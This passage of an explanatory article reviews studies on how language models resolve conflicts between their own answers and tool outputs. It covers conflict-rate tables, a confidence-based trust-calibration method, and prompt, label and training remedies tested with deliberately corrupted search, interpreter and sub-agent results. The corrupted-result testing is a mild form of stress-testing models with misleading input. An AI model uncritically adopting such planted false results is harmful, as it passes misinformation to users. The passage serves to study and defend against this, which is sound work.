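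The particular result can change these odds. If the interpreter prints −1691 when the answer can't be negative, the probability $p$ drops to zero, and the model should keep its own answer or look for the fault. A model that defers whenever its tool is generally reliable would accept −1691 anyway.

A developer who has to choose between always using the tool's result and always keeping the model's own answer only needs to compare their overall accuracy, since questions that both get right count equally for either policy. But each policy gets wrong the questions that only the other source answers correctly. Only a model that judges each conflict separately can get those right too.

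### What seven models would gain from each policy

Cheng, Pan and Amiri's *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2025) includes a table from which readers can calculate how much is at stake in whether a model defers. They gave seven models questions from five well-known test sets, ranging from school maths to graduate-level science. They prompted each model to answer every question twice, once using only its internal memory and once using only external tools. They dropped responses that broke these instructions and recorded whether the two answers agreed and which were right.

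For GPT-4o, both answers were right on 74.2% of questions, only the tool answer on 7.2%, and only the prior answer on 2.7%. Always deferring would therefore give 74.2 + 7.2 = 81.4%, and never deferring 74.2 + 2.7 = 76.9%. A perfect choice in every conflict would give 84.1%. The same sums for all seven models are:

| Model | Questions with a conflict | Always the tool answer | Always the prior answer | Perfect choice |
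|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 81.4% | 76.9% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 76.0% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 26.9% | 70.6% | 73.9% | 82.2% |
| Watt-8B | 48.6% | 39.1% | 53.2% | 58.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 75.4% | 26.7% | 54.5% | 60.1% |
| Groq-Llama-3-8B | 83.2% | 11.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |

Always deferring is the better fixed policy for the first three models but not for the other four, and it would halve QwQ's accuracy. Qwen-2.5-72B could gain the most from judging each conflict separately, because choosing perfectly would beat its better fixed policy by 8.3 points.

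Cheng and colleagues also showed the models both answers and asked them to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o was wrong 41.9% of the time when only the tool answer was right, and 41.7% of the time when only the prior answer was right. Given the counts above, it answered about 80.0% of questions correctly. It would have scored higher by following the tool every time than it did by judging each conflict.

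The study has several weaknesses. The "tool" answers came from telling the model to use only tools, so they measure its skill at using tools as much as the tools' reliability. QwQ's 26.7% accuracy with tools is too low to be that of a working calculator on test sets that include school maths. The shares add up to only 97.7% for GPT-4o and 95.8% for DeepSeek-V3, and the missing questions could reverse DeepSeek-V3's result but not GPT-4o's. The text gives a mean conflict rate of 49.8%, but the seven rates in the table average 39.9%.

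The paper's interpretation of how models resolve conflicts is also doubtful. The paper concludes that QwQ almost never defers, on the grounds that QwQ was wrong only 0.1% of the time when the prior answer alone was right. But a model that never deferred would be wrong almost every time the tool alone was right, and QwQ was wrong in only 24.5% of those cases.

Cheng and colleagues then tried three remedies. A prompt warning of possible misinformation lowered the conflict rate by 0.3 to 4.3 points, depending on the model. Recasting the question as one about someone's opinion had mixed effects and slightly increased conflicts for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Adding retrieved documents reduced conflicts most, by 1.9 to 19.7 points, but they still conclude in the paper's summary that no method effectively resolved the conflicts. The conflict rate is also a poor measure of whether these methods work,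 because two answers can agree and both be wrong, as they were on 9.4% of questions for GPT-4o.

### Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration

To apply the rule, a system needs some estimate of $p$ for the result in front of it. Xu and colleagues, whose audit found that maths models often ignored correct results, used the model's confidence in its own code. Their method, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, requires no further training and works while the model is solving a problem:

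1. When the model makes a tool call, software extracts the code.
2. For each token of the code, the software takes the highest probability that the model gave to any candidate at that position.
3. The software combines these values into a single confidence score.
4. If the score is at least 0.96, the software inserts a message telling the model to trust the result. Otherwise it inserts one telling the model to think again.
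5. The model continues from the inserted message.

The score is a geometric mean. For a program of $n$ tokens whose highest probabilities are $m_1, \dots, m_n$,

$$\text{confidence} = (m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a program has three tokens with values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. Their product is 0.564, and its cube root, the geometric mean, is about 0.83. This is below 0.96, so the model receives the message to think again. Xu and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it gives more weight to small values than an ordinary average, which would be 0.85 here.

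Both messages are in the first person, as if the model had written them. One begins "I have great confidence in the code above" and tells the model to believe the result. The other begins "I have no confidence in the code above" and suggests improving the code or changing the line of reasoning. A low score therefore doesn't make the model discard the result, which it may still accept after another look.

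Xu and colleagues tested eight models on five sets of maths problems. Each model's average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, and no model did worse on any set. ReTool-32B improved most, from 61.7% to 69.2%, but much of that gain came from two competition sets with only 30 and 40 problems. SimpleTIR-7B went from 30.1% to 46.7% on Minerva Math but gained no more than 3.3 points on any of the other four sets.

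The method also reduced the share of wrong answers in which the model had ignored a correct result. In the parabola problem, the model now gave the interpreter's answer of 17 instead of keeping its own answer of 18. Models still ignored some results because they didn't always follow the inserted message. The four models for which Xu and colleagues report text length wrote 5% to 11% less on average, probably because they wrote less text disputing the interpreter's results.

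### Is confidence in the code a good proxy for a correct result?

The best evidence that the score is informative comes from changing the threshold. With a very low threshold, the model always receives the message to trust the result, and with a very high one, it always receives the message to think again. Accuracy was lower at both extremes than in between, and it varied little for thresholds from 0.93 to 0.98. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, choosing the message by confidence would be no better than choosing at random, and accuracy at intermediate thresholds should have fallen between the accuracies at the two extremes.

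Xu and colleagues also compared the score with the ratings of a process reward model, a language model trained to grade steps of reasoning. The model's confidence in the code was higher when the grader rated the preceding reasoning more highly. Because the grader rated the reasoning, this is only indirect evidence about whether confidence predicts correct program output. A more direct test would group programs by confidence and count how many in each group returned the right value.

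The score may be high for a wrong program and low for a correct one. A single wrong number or comparison sign can make a program's output wrong, but one doubtful token has little effect on the score of a long program. If the model is certain of every other token, one token with a probability of 0.60 brings the score below 0.96 only when the program has 12 tokens or fewer. A program can also score low because the model gave similar probabilities to two variable names, even though the choice doesn't affect the output.

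The score also uses the probability of the most likely token, even if the model wrote a different one. Suppose the model gives 43 a probability of 0.9 and 34 a probability of 0.1, treating each number as one token. If it writes 34, the program computes the wrong product, but the score still counts 0.9 for that token. This can't happen with the two models that always chose the most probable token, but the others sampled theirs with some randomness.

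Most importantly, the score depends on the code, not on the result. A model will be highly confident in `print(37 * 43)`, so the method would lead it to trust a corrupted result of 1691 as much as the correct 1591. This hardly matters with a working interpreter, which is what Xu and colleagues used. With a faulty tool, the method could make models adopt more wrong results than they would without it.

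### Comparing confidence in two answers

Wu and colleagues' ClashEval study includes a correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without a retrieved document. It averages the probabilities of the words in each answer and keeps the answer with the higher average.

The raw averages are hard to compare because a model may be more confident in general when it has a text to copy from. A second version therefore compares ranks. Suppose the answer without the document averages 0.80, which is higher than 90% of the model's other answers without documents. The answer with the document averages 0.90, which is higher than only 40% of its other answers with documents. The first version would follow the document, and the second would keep the prior answer.

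The version with ranks raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 14 points but made the model reject more correct documents. This version needs a collection of earlier answers for the ranking and access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It fails when the model is confidently wrong, as GPT-4o often was about drug dosages.

### Prompts to compare, verify or disclose

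Developers who can't see a model's probabilities can still change its instructions. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models and tested them with correct and corrupted results. In the search test, the instructions were roughly as follows:

- Compare: identify the claim on which the answer depends, and check the search result against prior knowledge and the terms of the task.
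- Verify: if a result conflicts with either of these, run one substantially different search for independent evidence against it.
- Disclose: if the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user what the competing claims are and what each is based on.

In each cell, the first figure is accuracy with correct results and the second is the adoption rate for wrong ones:

| Tool | No instruction added | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
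|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code interpreter | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

All three instructions lowered average adoption, but none came close to eliminating it. Yang and colleagues recommend Verify because it lowered adoption without reducing accuracy. Disclose had the smallest effect, though it mainly concerns what the model tells the user, which the adoption rate doesn't measure.

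The measured improvement for search is slightly too large, because the instructions also changed which questions led the model to a corrupted result. On questions that led it to one both with and without the instruction, Compare lowered adoption by 5.3 points and Verify by 4.0.

Whether an instruction is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let $w$ be the share of wrong results, $a$ the fall in adoption and $l$ the loss of accuracy with correct results. Even if the model gave the right answer every time it newly rejected a wrong result, the instruction would improve overall accuracy only when

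$$w \times a > (1 - w) \times l$$

For Compare in the search test, $a$ is 5.3 and $l$ is 3.3, so more than 38% of the search results would have to be wrong. For Verify, $a$ is 4.0 and $l$ is about 0.1, so 3% would be enough.

These averages combine very different results from individual models. Qwen3-30B accounted for nearly all of the accuracy lost under Compare in the search test, falling from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models stayed within a point of their earlier scores. Qwen3-30B received a corrupted result on only 204 questions under Compare, against 381 under Verify, so the instruction may have led it to answer from memory without searching.

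With the interpreter, the Compare instruction lowered GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate from 48.8% to 23.7%, while the Verify instruction lowered it only to 41.3%. Verify had the larger effect on GPT-5.4-nano, lowering its rate from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Compare lowered it to 53.3%. Because the two models responded differently, a developer would have to test the instructions on the model they plan to use.

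With the sub-agent, adoption may have been lower under Compare partly because the summaries included less information. On novels, adoption of the false claims fell from 33.0% to 11.4%, but the share of summaries that included the true claims also fell, from 60.0% to 49.5%.

The experiment probably understates how well Verify works for search, because follow-up searches returned the same false answer. On the real web, a second search might find a correct page. The Verify instruction also differs from Lai and Huang's prompt of the same name, which favoured the passage.

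### Reliability labels

The provider of a tool often knows more about its reliability than the model does. Yang and colleagues therefore attached labels to corrupted search results and told the same six models to consider the labels. The labels either named a source, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, or rated reliability with a number or as "high" or "low".

The "low" label worked best, but the models still adopted 70.3% of the false answers, compared with 75.4% without labels and 74.9% with the "high" label. All six models adopted fewer false answers under "low" than under "high". The source labels brought the average down to between 71.1% and 72.4%, with little difference between Wikipedia and Reddit. When the prompt didn't tell the models to consider the labels, none of the labels had a clear effect on the average.

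The effect may have been small partly because every result in a search carried the same label. A model that reads five results marked "low", all giving the same answer, has no better source to turn to. Labels might help more when a reliable page contradicts an unreliable one. Yang and colleagues labeled only corrupted results, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if a provider marked a correct result "low".

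### Training models to resist wrong results

Yang and colleagues also tried to change the models themselves, using searches with correct and corrupted results. They compared three common training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example transcripts. One version used 194 transcripts with correct results, and a "recovery" version added 64 in which a model had resisted a corrupted result.
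- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. There were 327 pairs, each with a response that resisted a corrupted result and one that adopted it.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model answer the same prompt several times and reinforces the answers that score better than the rest of the group. Here an answer scored a point if it was correct, whether or not the search result was.

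The first row shows each model before training, and the others show the change in percentage points. As before, accuracy with correct results comes first and adoption of wrong ones second:

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% / 83.1% | 94.5% / 68.8% | 95.5% / 67.2% |
| SFT | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| SFT (recovery) | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
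| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

DPO was the only method that lowered adoption in all three models without a large loss of accuracy, but the reductions for GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B were small enough to be chance. SFT made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. All the SFT transcripts came from Qwen3-30B, so the other two models were trained on another model's outputs, which may explain why they lost more accuracy.

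GRPO largely preserved accuracy but didn't reliably reduce how often the model adopted false answers. It can only reinforce answers that the model already gives some of the time. In this experiment the model answered each prompt four times. If it adopted the false answer all four times, no attempt scored higher than the others, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. This would happen most often on the questions where the model was most easily misled.

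Yang and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a model learns to match the word probabilities of a teacher model. After distillation, Gemma-4-12B's accuracy when given correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly. Steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes, reduced adoption in some models but lowered accuracy when it was too strong.

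These training sets were tiny by the standards of commercial developers, and every example involved search. The results show that a few hundred such examples are not enough to teach these models when to reject a search result. More varied data might still work, especially if it included tasks where the model can work out for itself that the tool is wrong.
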